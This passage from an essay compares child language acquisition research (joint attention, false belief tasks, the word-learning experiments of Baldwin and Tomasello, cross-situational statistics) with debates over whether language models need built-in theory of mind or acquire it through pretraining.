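# Should intention understanding be built into language models or emerge from pretraining? The evidence from child language acquisition

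## Theory of mind, intention-reading and what building them in would mean

Children learning a first language have to work out what each new word refers to, and the scene in front of them is rarely enough to tell them. The standard illustration of this problem comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits a community whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "animal", "food" or "rabbit parts, still attached" would fit what the linguist saw just as well. Pointing does not help much, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that even complete evidence about how people behave would leave more than one possible translation. Children do learn what "rabbit" means, so developmental psychologists use the example to ask what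 narrows down the possible meanings for them.

Knowing what a speaker intends could help a child work out what a word means. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, studied recordings of mothers and their 12-month-olds playing with a ball, a rubber duck, a teething ring, a stacking toy and various rattles. When a mother says "This is a duck!", a child who doesn't know the word could take it to mean any of the toys. A child who notices which toy she is attending to can rule out the others. A child who also grasps that she is saying what kind of thing it is can rule out "yellow" and "rubber" as meanings too. This kind of inference is central to the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of how children learn language. If the theory is right, a computer system that learns language might need something similar, and engineers would then have to decide whether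 to design it in or let it arise from training on text.

### Theory of mind and intention-reading

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because attributing them can be used to predict what others will do. They showed an adult chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a person struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the person stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the person was trying to do, but conceded that this experiment could not rule out that she had recognised a familiar sequence of events and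 picked the picture that completed it.

Here, theory of mind means the ability to attribute mental states such as goals, intentions and beliefs to others and to predict behaviour from them. Intention-reading is the part that infers what someone is trying to do or say, including which thing a speaker is talking about. Premack and Woodruff considered intention the mental state people attribute most widely. Intention-reading is separate from attributing beliefs, since a child who works out that her mother means the duck has to identify her mother's aim but need not suppose that her mother is wrong about anything. Researchers on word learning mostly study intention-reading, whereas researchers on language models have mostly tested whether a model can track what a character believes. A result about one ability tells us little, by itself, about the other.

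### The order in which children acquire these abilities

The parts of theory of mind appear years apart. Infants are sensitive to gaze and goals well before they speak. *Theory of mind*, a review by Carlson, Koenig and Harms (2013), reports that three-month-olds turn in the direction a face has been looking, and five-month-olds treat a reaching human hand as directed at a goal. By seven months, infants who see an actor reach for one of two toys then choose that toy themselves, but if the actor only touches it with the back of the hand, they choose at random.

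Next comes joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Infants begin to respond to other people's bids for joint attention, by following a look or a pointing finger, at around 6 to 12 months, and begin to make their own bids at around 9 to 15 months, according to *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* (Wengman and Forssman, 2025). The timing does not seem peculiar to Western families, since Carlson and colleagues describe a comparison of Canada, India and Peru in which infants in all three countries engaged in joint attention between 9 and 13 months.

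These ages depend, however, on how researchers define joint attention. Some count any moment when two people look at the same object, while others also require a sign of shared awareness. Sander and colleagues applied both criteria to the same recordings. The average episode lasted about 3 seconds under the looser criterion and about 29 seconds under the stricter one. Researchers who accept eye contact or gaze following have reported joint attention at five months, while those who require the child to take an active part have found it only around the first birthday.

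Infants recognise some words at 6 to 9 months and usually say their first at about 12 months, just as joint attention is developing. This timing alone cannot establish that joint attention leads to language. Wengman and Forssman followed 70 Swedish children from 10 to 24 months and found no significant effect of joint attention by itself on later vocabulary.

Children understand wants before beliefs. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025) write in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* that at around 18 months children recognise that another person may want something different from what they want themselves, and that most children say "want" by about two. The words "think" and "know" also appear early, but mostly in set phrases. A toddler who says "I think it's a dog" may mean little more than "maybe it's a dog". Children begin to talk about what someone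 else thinks at about three or three and a half.

The best-known milestone is passing the false belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person whose belief is wrong. In the classic version a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where he will look. The right answer is the cupboard. To give it, the child has to set aside what she knows about the chocolate and predict from what Maxi believes. (In a common variant, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box, and many of the tests that researchers have given to language models descend from that story.)

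*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of this kind. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Up to about 41 months they still did worse than chance, which is 50% when the chocolate can be in only two places. The younger children were therefore consistently saying that Maxi would look where the chocolate really was, rather than guessing. Performance reached 50% at about 44 months and was reliably above chance from 48 months. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year of age. Some changes to the story helped, such as telling the child that the mother moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, but they helped children of all ages about equally, so older children still did better.

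Researchers dispute whether children understand false beliefs well before age four. Several laboratories reported that children in their second year look longer when a character acts against the belief it should hold, or look ahead to where the character wrongly expects to find something. De Villiers and de Villiers note that many attempts to replicate such findings have failed. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a large collaboration between laboratories, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler contrast, between a character who knows something and one who does not. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults differed between the two cases. Those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not show the predicted difference, and it is unclear whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the method failed to detect it. Age four is therefore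 a safe date for when children can answer the false-belief question aloud, but a less certain one for when any underlying abilities develop.

### Where a designer could build social understanding in

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, an automatic procedure works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the values to make each word that actually comes next slightly more probable. Nobody labels sentences as being about beliefs. But suppose the text is a story that reads "Maxi comes back and goes straight to the…" A model that has kept track of what Maxi saw will predict the next word better than one that has not. This is the main reason for thinking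 that some grasp of other minds could arise from prediction alone.

Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, on people's judgements about which of two responses is better, or on tasks that earn a reward. Any ability a language model has must come from pretraining, post-training or an interaction between them, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

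Data never fully determine what a learner concludes from them, which is the problem Quine's linguist faces. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others before or apart from the data. A child who assumes that new words name whole objects will settle on "rabbit" over "rabbit parts" with no further evidence. Neural networks also have inductive biases, which come from how their units connect and how training adjusts them.

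An ability is emergent if the model acquires it in general-purpose training that did not target it, and built in if somebody put it there by design. There are four places to put it:

- Structure. A network could have a standing bias towards information about people and other agents. Hu and colleagues mention this as something worth wanting and leave open how to implement it.
- Objective or training environment. Developers could reward a model whenever a listener manages to pick the right picture out of several from the model's description, a set-up known as a referential game.
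- Data. Developers could choose pretraining text that is rich in sentences with words like "know" and "believe".
- Run-time program. A program could keep a list of what each character in a story has seen and hand that list to the model before it answers. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the word "harness" for the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called.

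Changing a model's structure changes the learner itself, while adding a run-time program may leave the model unchanged. The whole system can then track beliefs that the model alone cannot. Post-training is harder to classify. If developers reward helpful answers in general and the model gets better at false belief tasks as a side effect, the improvement is emergent on the definition above. It is built in if they reward the model for predicting what its partner believes. Published accounts of commercial models seldom give enough detail to tell which happened.

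### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments from children to language models tend to conflate several questions. One is whether children need intention-reading to learn language. Intention-reading might speed up word learning without being necessary for it, or it might matter a great deal for a child's first words and hardly at all for grammar.

Language may also help children acquire theory of mind. De Villiers and de Villiers think that sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread" play a special part, because the whole sentence can be true while the clause after "that" is false. A child who has mastered this construction has a way of representing a false thought as somebody else's. This is compatible with children using intention-reading to learn language. Infants could use it to learn their first words, and three-year-olds could then use sentences to come to understand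 false beliefs.

Evidence from children cannot settle whether a language model needs theory of mind or intention-reading built in. Even if children could not learn words without reading intentions, a model might learn the same vocabulary another way, from far more language than any child hears. If children learn about beliefs from sentences, that is some reason to expect a model to do so too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) addresses this possibility, as part of a wider debate over which aspects of human cognition can emerge from the statistical patterns of language alone. A model could also learn language well without built-in social understanding and still misjudge what its users want, so developers might build it in to help the model understand them.

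### Matching people's answers and matching their computation

Whether a model has theory of mind depends on what counts as having it, and Hu and colleagues separate two standards that researchers often confuse. When people see an action *A*, they infer a mental state *M* behind it by some mental process *f*. A model given a description of the same action produces its own answer *M′* by its own process *f′*. The first standard requires that *M′* equal *M*, meaning that the model gives the answers people give. The second requires that *f′* be the same as *f*, meaning that the model reaches its answers by the same computation.

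A program that stores a long table of products, for example, will answer many multiplication problems correctly without multiplying anything, and adding each missed problem to the table will raise its score without changing how it works. Hu and colleagues give a second example, based on the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its own forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

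"The model has theory of mind" can accordingly be a claim of increasing strength. It may mean that the answers match, or that the computation matches as well, or that the matching computation is theory-like in a specific sense: the reasoner has a model of how mental states produce actions and runs it backwards. In the usual mathematical form,

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state).

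Suppose a child sees Maxi walk to the cupboard. He is likely to do that if he thinks the chocolate is there and unlikely to if he thinks it is in the drawer, so the child concludes that he thinks it is in the cupboard, unless she had strong reason to expect otherwise. Psychologists disagree about whether people reason this way. Some think we simulate what we would do in the other person's place, and others think we read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. This is a problem for the stricter standard, because nobody can yet say exactly what *f* is.

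Hu and colleagues still prefer the stricter standard, and they trace much of the disagreement about language models to the difference between the two standards. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind have mostly shown that the models' answers match people's, while sceptics have mostly altered the tests to see whether the match survives. In one standard item, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The altered item makes the bag transparent, so a system that has only learned the rule that characters believe labels should fail it. But failure is also ambiguous, because the altered item requires some knowledge of what transparency implies, and human participants do worse on such items than on the originals.

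Premack and Woodruff had the same problem with Sarah, whose choices fitted both an understanding of the man's purpose and a memory for familiar sequences. In word learning, too, one child might learn "duck" by tracking which objects are around when she hears the word, and another by working out what her mother meant. Their vocabularies could be identical, so psychologists who want to know which method real children use have had to devise situations in which the two methods would give a word different meanings.

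## The view that children learn words by working out what the speaker means

Many of those situations come from psychologists who believe that children learn words mainly by working out what the speaker means. Michael Tomasello has developed this view furthest. He argues that children need two broad sets of skills to learn a language. One is intention-reading, which for him includes sharing attention with another person, following and directing attention with gestures such as pointing, and recognising what a speaker is trying to communicate. The other is pattern finding, or noticing what different experiences have in common and generalising from it.

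Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, give an example of how intention-reading and pattern-finding depend on each other. A toddler's teddy bear disappears from sight and her caregiver says "bear gone". She knows no grammar yet, so she can only guess from the situation that the whole phrase is about the bear vanishing. Later a ball disappears and she hears "ball gone". By comparing the two phrases and events, she can work out that "bear" and "ball" name the toys and that "X gone" means that whatever X names has disappeared. When somebody then asks for the bear by saying "gimme bear", she already recognises "bear" and has much less left to guess. Intention-reading gives her meanings to generalise over, and the patterns she finds help her work out what the next speaker means.

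A child's guesses about meaning can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke mention a Flemish toddler who sometimes heard "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") as the family left the day-care centre. At home, the toddler began to say it when leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The child had understood that the phrase was a way of saying goodbye, but not that it referred to the weekend. In this account, children correct such mistakes through use, because phrases that help them communicate become established, while phrases that cause confusion change function or disappear.

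Tomasello's theory competes with the view that children solve Quine's problem by starting with assumptions specific to words, such as that a new word names a whole object. In *The social-pragmatic theory of word learning*, Tomasello (2000) argues that children do not need these assumptions. A child with flexible enough social skills can work out from the situation whether an adult is naming a toy or describing what it does, and a strong bias towards objects would make verbs harder to learn.

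The psychologist Paul Bloom defended a related position in *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words* (2000). According to a review on LINGUIST List, Bloom argues against the idea that children learn words by picking up correlations between words and their contexts. People often say a word when the thing it names is absent, and other animals that are good at learning associations are poor at learning words. In Bloom's view, the crucial ability is theory of mind rather than a special mechanism for words. People use theory of mind for many other purposes, and it lets a child infer what an adult is talking about.

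Neither Tomasello's account nor Bloom's requires children to understand false beliefs before they can talk. Both predict that when a child hears a word while looking at one thing, and the speaker means another, the child will take the word to refer to the thing the speaker means.

### Following the speaker's gaze

Dare Baldwin tested this by varying whether infants and the speaker were looking at the same object. In the first study (1991), Baldwin taught 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months names for unfamiliar toys. In "follow-in" labelling, the experimenter looked at and named the toy that the infant was already looking at. In "discrepant" labelling, the experimenter looked at and named a different toy. The infants then answered comprehension questions about the new words. If infants attach a new word to whatever they are looking at, they should learn the follow-in names correctly but attach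 the discrepant names to the wrong toy. The infants learned the follow-in names and showed no tendency to make that mistake after discrepant labelling.

However, an infant who noticed that the adult was looking elsewhere could have avoided the mistake without learning the right answer. *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (Baldwin, 1993) therefore compared 48 infants in three age groups. Half heard questions like "Where's the peri?" The other half heard "Where's the one you like?", to check whether infants chose the right toy merely because they liked it. The 14- and 15-month-olds did not learn reliably even when the experimenter named the toy they were looking at. Only the 18- and 19-month-olds picked out the correct toy after the experimenter had named a toy they were not looking at.

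That progression is clear, but half the infants answered the preference question, so only about eight in each age group can have answered the question about the word. Later researchers have not always found success so early. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* summarizes this literature and puts success at 24 months, with younger children doing better than chance only when the adult names what they are already looking at. There is good reason to believe that children acquire this ability, but less reason to believe that they have it by 18 months.

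Another of Baldwin's experiments made the gap between seeing and hearing wider. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* describes the procedure:

1. The experimenter shows the child one unfamiliar object on one side of a table and another on the other side, several times.
2. Out of the child's sight, the experimenter puts each object in its own opaque bucket and sets the buckets on the two sides of the table.
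3. The experimenter looks into one bucket and says "Modi!"
4. The experimenter takes out the object from the *other* bucket first and lets the child examine it. Only then does the child see the object that the experimenter had been looking at.
5. With both objects in a clear container, the experimenter asks, "Can you get me the modi?"

After hearing "modi", the child first sees the wrong object. Even so, 19-month-olds tended to choose the object from the bucket the experimenter had looked into. If they had linked the word to the first object they saw after hearing it, they would have chosen the other one.

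Baldwin and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which a word and an object coincided but the speaker was not talking about the object. As Bannard and Tomasello (2012) describe in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, some children heard a new word from an adult who was attending to an object with them, while others heard it from an adult they could not see and believed to be on the telephone. In a later comprehension test, only the first group appeared to have learned the word.

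### Words for things the speaker has in mind

Gaze is a very direct clue, but adults often talk about things that neither they nor the child can see. Tomasello and Barton (1994), in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts*, tested whether 24-month-olds could learn a word without anyone showing them what it named. An adult told the child, "Let's find the gazzer," and searched among five objects whose names the child didn't know. With some children she found the right one at once, and with the others she first picked up two wrong objects and rejected them with obvious disappointment. She said nothing else about the search and only looked delighted when she found the target.

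Children who watched the longer search learned "gazzer" just as well as those who saw the adult find the object immediately. If they had attached the word to the next object they saw, they should have chosen the first object she rejected. To learn it, they had to remember that she was looking for something and wait until she seemed satisfied. Tomasello and other colleagues later got the same result with 48 children aged 18 months.

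The adult was delighted only about the target, so a child might have learned to attach the word to the most exciting object. *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions* (Tomasello and Akhtar, 1995) describes a further experiment that removed this clue. Children first learned where several objects were, including one in a toy barn. The adult then used a new word to say what she wanted to find, went to the barn and could not open it. The children did not see the object again until the test, but they still picked it out. Eighteen-month-olds did the same. A child might do this just by remembering what was in the barn as the adult walked towards it, but not by connecting the word with anything the child was looking at.

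Tomasello and Barton also studied verbs. An adult said "Let's go twang it" and then did two things to a toy, one deliberately and one as if by accident. Children learned "twang" as the name of the deliberate action, even when the accident came first.

In all these experiments the children knew whether they were looking for the name of an object or of an action, which Quine's linguist does not know. Tomasello and Akhtar therefore tested 36 children, on average 27 months old, with a new word that could name either. The adult exclaimed "Modi!" each time she dropped an unfamiliar toy down a chute or catapulted it into the air. In the two minutes beforehand, some children had played with the toy in other ways, so only the action was new. Others had watched the adult do the same action with familiar things, like a ball and a spoon, so only the toy was new. Each child heard the word ten times.

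The adult then said "Show me modi", which left open whether she wanted a thing or an action. Children took the word to mean whichever was new. Control children went through the same events but heard "Watch this!" instead of the word, so the researchers could tell whether the others were responding to the word or just repeating what they had enjoyed.

In a second experiment, Tomasello and Akhtar varied the adult's behaviour instead of novelty. Children learned the new word as a name for the action when the adult first prepared the apparatus in a way that showed she wanted them to perform it, and as a name for the object when she didn't. So if two-year-olds assume that new words name whole objects, they give up the assumption easily. The preparation experiment seems the better evidence for intention-reading, because novelty attracts attention whether or not anyone is speaking. That problem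 later became central to the dispute over a related study by Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello (1996).

### Joint attention and later vocabulary

These experiments show that toddlers can learn words by working out what a speaker means when an adult arranges the situation carefully, but they don't show how much of a child's vocabulary is learned this way. If intention-reading matters a lot at home, infants who are better at following and sharing attention should learn words faster.

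Several studies that followed infants over time have linked shared attention with adults to early communication and word learning. Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998) followed 24 infants monthly from 9 to 15 months of age. Infants communicated better early on if they spent more time jointly engaged with their mothers and if their mothers talked more about what the infants were already attending to. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) reported that infants who were ahead in following an adult's gaze before their first birthday understood nearly twice as many words at 18 months as other infants.

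In *Infant gaze following and pointing predict accelerated vocabulary growth*, Brooks and Meltzoff (2008) had infants aged 10 or 11 months watch an adult turn to look at an object, then tracked the words the children could say up to the age of two. Infants who followed the adult's gaze and looked at the object for longer gained vocabulary faster, even after the researchers accounted for their mothers' education.

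Reviewers disagree about how typical these results are. Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, found 17 studies of the link between gaze following and vocabulary, most with positive results. One study linked infants' gaze following at 10.5 months to the number of mental-state words they used at two and a half. But Wengman and Forssman cite a more recent review, by Astor and Gredebäck, in which most studies of joint attention and language found no link. Çetinçelik and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles, which may explain part of the difference, since null results are harder to publish.

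The average association is also fairly small. Kristen Bottema-Beutel's meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Joint Attention and Language in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2016), combined 605 correlations from 71 reports and datasets, covering 1,859 autistic and 1,835 typically developing participants. Among typically developing children, joint attention correlated at 0.27 with the language they understood and at 0.22 with the language they produced. Squaring these correlations shows that joint attention statistically accounts for about 7% and 5% of the variation in language between children. For autistic children, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.45, which account for about 18% and 20% of the variation.

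Bottema-Beutel suggests that nearly all typically developing children have enough joint attention for language to develop, so having more makes little difference. Similarly, height depends little on diet among people who all eat well, though nobody grows without food. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with joint attention being necessary, and a strong correlation would not show that it is necessary.

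Something else might also cause both joint attention and vocabulary growth. Parents who talk more may produce children who are better at joint attention and know more words. Or the cause may be the infant's own concentration. Çetinçelik and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues in which joint attention at nine months predicted vocabulary only when the infant kept looking at the object. Infants who kept looking at an object while a parent named it learned more words, whether or not the parent was also looking at it.

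Sander and colleagues found some evidence that shared awareness helps explain vocabulary beyond shared looking alone. When they counted all shared looking as joint attention, vocabulary at 15 months correlated with how much of it coincided with the mother naming things. Under a stricter definition, in which mother or child starts the episode, the other responds and the first acknowledges the response, vocabulary correlated with both that overlap and how long the episodes lasted. The stricter definition fitted the data much better, but its advantage was far smaller when the researchers predicted the vocabulary of children left out of the calculation. There it explained 62% of the variation on average, compared with 57% for the looser definition.

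There were only 39 pairs. The stricter definition also counts touching and talking, so a long episode may reflect how absorbed a mother and child were in a toy as much as what the child understood about her. *Caregivers Use Joint Attention to Support Sign Language Acquisition in Deaf Children* (2025), a study of 36 deaf children learning American Sign Language, also found larger vocabularies where attempts to start joint attention succeeded more often. How often the child started it made no significant difference. The study measured attention and vocabulary at the same time, so larger vocabularies may have made joint attention easier.

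Researchers can test whether joint attention causes language to improve by teaching it, as clinicians already do with autistic children. Manwaring and Stevens (2017), in *Does Teaching Joint Attention Improve Language in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder?*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that it may help, though results varied a lot. However, Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron (2023), in *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism*, cite one meta-analysis in which such programmes clearly improved joint attention and a more recent one in which the average effect on language was not significant.

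### Word learning in autistic children

Autism offers another test of this view, because low joint attention is one of the signs clinicians use to diagnose it. If children learn words by reading intentions, autistic children should learn them less well or differently. Baron-Cohen, Baldwin and Crowson (1997) gave autistic children Baldwin's discrepant labelling task. Most of them thought the new word named the toy they themselves were looking at, a mistake that typically developing toddlers avoid. Most children in a comparison group with learning disabilities followed the speaker's gaze.

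Bloom saw autism as support for the theory. According to a review in Metapsychology, he argued that severely autistic people have trouble learning words, and that those with better language tend to do better on tasks about other people's thoughts. This fits the theory, but it also fits the opposite possibility, that language helps children understand beliefs.

The autistic children in Preissler and Carey (2005) also had difficulty keeping track of what a speaker meant to refer to. But when shown a familiar item and one they had no name for, they matched a new word to the nameless item as well as typically developing 24-month-olds did. They might have done it by elimination, since the other item already had a name. Children who have trouble working out what a speaker means can therefore still do at least one kind of word learning that appears to depend on that skill.

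It is also unclear whether autistic children are unable to follow gaze or infer what people mean. In *Gaze Following and Attention to Objects in Infants at Familial Risk*, infants who later received an autism diagnosis looked first at the object an adult was looking at as often as other infants, but they looked at it for less time. None of the groups learned the words, probably because the task was too hard. Camero, Gallego and Martínez (2023), in *Gaze Following as an Early Diagnostic Marker of Autism*, compared 57 autistic toddlers with 57 typically developing ones as they learned made-up words. The autistic toddlers looked almost only at the objects, while the others also looked at the speaker's eyes and mouth.

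Older autistic children can do better. In *From encoding to remembering*, Trice and Qi (2025) taught eight new words to 49 autistic children aged six to nine. Four of the words could refer to only one new object, and for the other four the children had to infer what the speaker meant. They inferred correctly more often than chance would predict, and 15 minutes later they remembered the inferred words better than the other four. But all of the children already spoke, so the experiment cannot show how they learned their first words.

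Kissine and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of how far language in autism depends on joint attention. In 28 of them, joint attention was associated with language beyond the earliest stage. But half of those 28 did not control for non-verbal intelligence, which affects both, and 11 included children without a clear autism diagnosis. Kissine and colleagues considered only two of the 28 unequivocal. In another 20 studies, joint attention was associated with the first steps into language, such as a small vocabulary of single words, and they think this is the best-supported role for it. The remaining 23 found no clear relationship, or found children who had learned to talk despite low joint attention. Some of these 23 were small, but others had between 90 and 180 participants.

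Some autistic people seem to learn language with very little communication. Christopher, an adult whom linguists have studied for his extraordinary talent for languages, taught himself foreign languages mostly from written material. Some autistic children reportedly speak a language that nobody around them uses, apparently learned from screens. Others become intensely interested in letters and written words very early, although it is not clear that this leads to ordinary reading or speech.

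These cases matter because even one child who learned a first language without reading anyone's intentions would show that intention-reading isn't necessary for learning a language, however much it helps most children. Nobody has clearly documented such a child. In the best cases, the person was learning a second language and may already have learned the first one socially. And a child who rarely points or makes eye contact may still understand what people mean, since researchers designed the standard measures around the behaviour of typical toddlers. There is good evidence that typically developing toddlers use a speaker's intentions to learn words, and fairly good evidence that joint attention helps language get started. There is much less evidence that nobody could learn a language any other way.

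### From children to machines

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) make the strongest version of the argument about machines. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of words, and the communicative intent of the person who uses it. A model trained only to predict text is given the forms but never the intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

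They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well, because the octopus can imitate earlier replies. But then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use sticks to fend it off. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks, so it cannot give useful advice.

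Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that children learn language just by hearing it, and they use evidence from developmental psychology to reject it. They cite an experiment in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds in live sessions with a speaker, but not from recordings. They also cite Baldwin's work on joint attention. In their view, children learn language by interacting with people about a world they share.

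The autism cases weaken this conclusion. A child who learns a language from videos has not interacted with the speakers, though she can see what they are doing, which a model trained on text cannot. The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition of meaning. Someone who thinks much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words can agree that the octopus does not know what a bear is and still say it knows something about the meaning of "bear". Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intended.

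Beuls and Van Eecke make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They accept that predicting text can teach a model a lot about meaning. "Salmon" and "cod" both appear near "swim", "water" and "dinner", while "cod" appears more often with "chips" and "salmon" with "river", so the distribution of words reflects how the two fish are alike and how they differ. But people's intentions and surroundings affect what the model learns only by affecting which words occur together. Beuls and Van Eecke say this is why large language models need enormous amounts of data, absorb biases from their text, and have trouble with human-like reasoning, both logical and pragmatic (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words).

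The studies Beuls and Van Eecke cite on reasoning date from 2024 or earlier, when models were much weaker, so this part of their case needs checking against newer studies. The amount of data models need is a more direct contrast with children, who learn to talk from far less language. Beuls and Van Eecke would build intention-reading into the learning process by having artificial agents acquire words and grammar as they communicate with each other about a shared environment.

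## The view that attention and statistics are enough

Since the late 1990s, Linda Smith, Chen Yu and their colleagues have argued that children don't need to read intentions to start learning words. On this view, early word learning can rely on abilities that children use for everything else. They attend to some things more than others, remember what they have encountered, and notice which things tend to occur together.

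Infants recognise some words well before their first birthday, yet many studies have found that even 18-month-olds have trouble working out which object a speaker means by a new word. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, took this as a sign that infants have some other way of learning words. Two-year-olds do use social cues, but Smith, Suanda and Yu (2014), in *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, point out that this skill develops while children are learning words and may partly result from learning them, in which case it can't explain how word learning begins.

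Smith and Yu also think that Quine's example makes word learning look harder than it is, because his linguist has to interpret a single scene. Parents direct 300 to 400 utterances an hour at their children, so a child who can't tell what a word means today will probably hear it again tomorrow with different things around her.

### How two ambiguous scenes can fix a word's meaning

Smith and Yu illustrate the idea with a child who sees a ball and a bat and hears the words "bat" and "ball". She knows neither word and can't tell which goes with which. Later she sees a ball and a dog and hears "ball" and "dog". Suppose she keeps count of how often each word has coincided with each object:

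| Word heard | Ball in view | Bat in view | Dog in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "bat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner has heard "ball" twice with the ball present and only once with each of the other objects, so the ball is her best guess, though she could not have worked this out from either scene alone. She has heard "bat" equally often with the bat and the ball. But if she also tends to give each object only one name, she can conclude that "bat" means the bat, because the ball already has a name. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning because the learner tracks which things are present across many uses of a word. According to Smith and colleagues, most models of it include some competition of this kind between words.

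Counting how often words and objects occur together solves only part of Quine's problem. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, so no amount of counting will separate the two. The child in the example already sees the world as whole objects, and she uses the counts only to learn which object goes with which word.

Smith and Yu tested whether infants can learn this way, using 28 infants aged about 12 months and 27 aged about 14 months. Each slide showed two brightly coloured, unfamiliar shapes for four seconds while loudspeakers played two made-up words, such as "bosa" and "kaki", in an order unrelated to the shapes' positions. There were six words, six shapes and 30 slides. The training took less than four minutes, including the Sesame Street characters shown between slides to keep the infants watching. Each word occurred ten times with its own shape and about twice with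 each of the others.

In each test trial, the infants saw two of the shapes for eight seconds and heard one word four times. Infants in this kind of task tend to look longer at whatever they hear named. The 12-month-olds looked at the shapes for an average of 5.6 seconds per trial, and the 14-month-olds for 6.1 seconds. Both groups looked reliably longer at the shape that had been paired with the word. This preference was reliable for four of the six words at each age, and 46 of the 55 infants looked longer at the paired shape on average.

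The infants had no speaker to interpret, because the voice was a recording and their mothers kept their eyes shut. The experiment is therefore good evidence that infants can connect words with objects without reading anyone's intentions, but weaker evidence that they learned what the words mean. Smith and Yu accept that the infants may only have formed stronger associations for the right pairs than for the wrong ones, without learning that a word refers to something. Someone who thinks, as Bloom does, that word learning is more than association could therefore accept the result without giving up that view.

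The finding may also be fragile. Smith and Yu replicated it themselves, but Colosimo's doctoral thesis, *Visual Dynamics of Cross Situational Word Learning, Object Perception, and Discrimination* (2019), reports three close versions of the experiment, the last intended as an exact replication. The infants as a group showed no learning in any of them, and Colosimo concluded that the method may not produce robust word learning in infants. Hostility to the theory probably doesn't explain these results, since Larissa Samuelson, a long-standing collaborator of Smith's, supervised the thesis.

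The wider literature is more encouraging. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, describe cross-situational learning in children of various ages, older adults and people learning a second language. Autistic children did about as well as other children with similar vocabularies, though they took longer to pick the right object. This would be expected if cross-situational learning doesn't depend on social cues. However, most of the studies used few words and little ambiguity, and few tested what people remembered later. In a study of 16 adults with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, seven did no better than chance.

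Researchers also disagree about what the learner remembers. In the table above, she keeps every count. In a rival account called "propose but verify", she makes one guess about each word and keeps it until a scene contradicts it. A child who first guessed that "ball" meant the bat would have to guess again when she heard "ball" with no bat in sight. Roembke and colleagues think people probably do some of both. Adults learn words faster the second time even when they seemed to have learned nothing the first time, which suggests they had kept partial knowledge. Some evidence suggests, however, that young children keep only one guess. In both accounts, the learner can work out what words mean without thinking about the speaker.

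### Whether the statistics of real life are good enough

A learner of this kind can only count what she notices and remembers. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which one shape stayed in place for five slides in a row while the other changed on every slide. Overall, each word still appeared with each shape as often as before. About half of the infants looked only at the changing shape and failed to learn the words, while those who looked at both shapes learned them. In another experiment, 16-month-olds learned only the pairs that were repeated on successive slides, while 20-month-olds also learned pairs whose repetitions were separated by many other slides.

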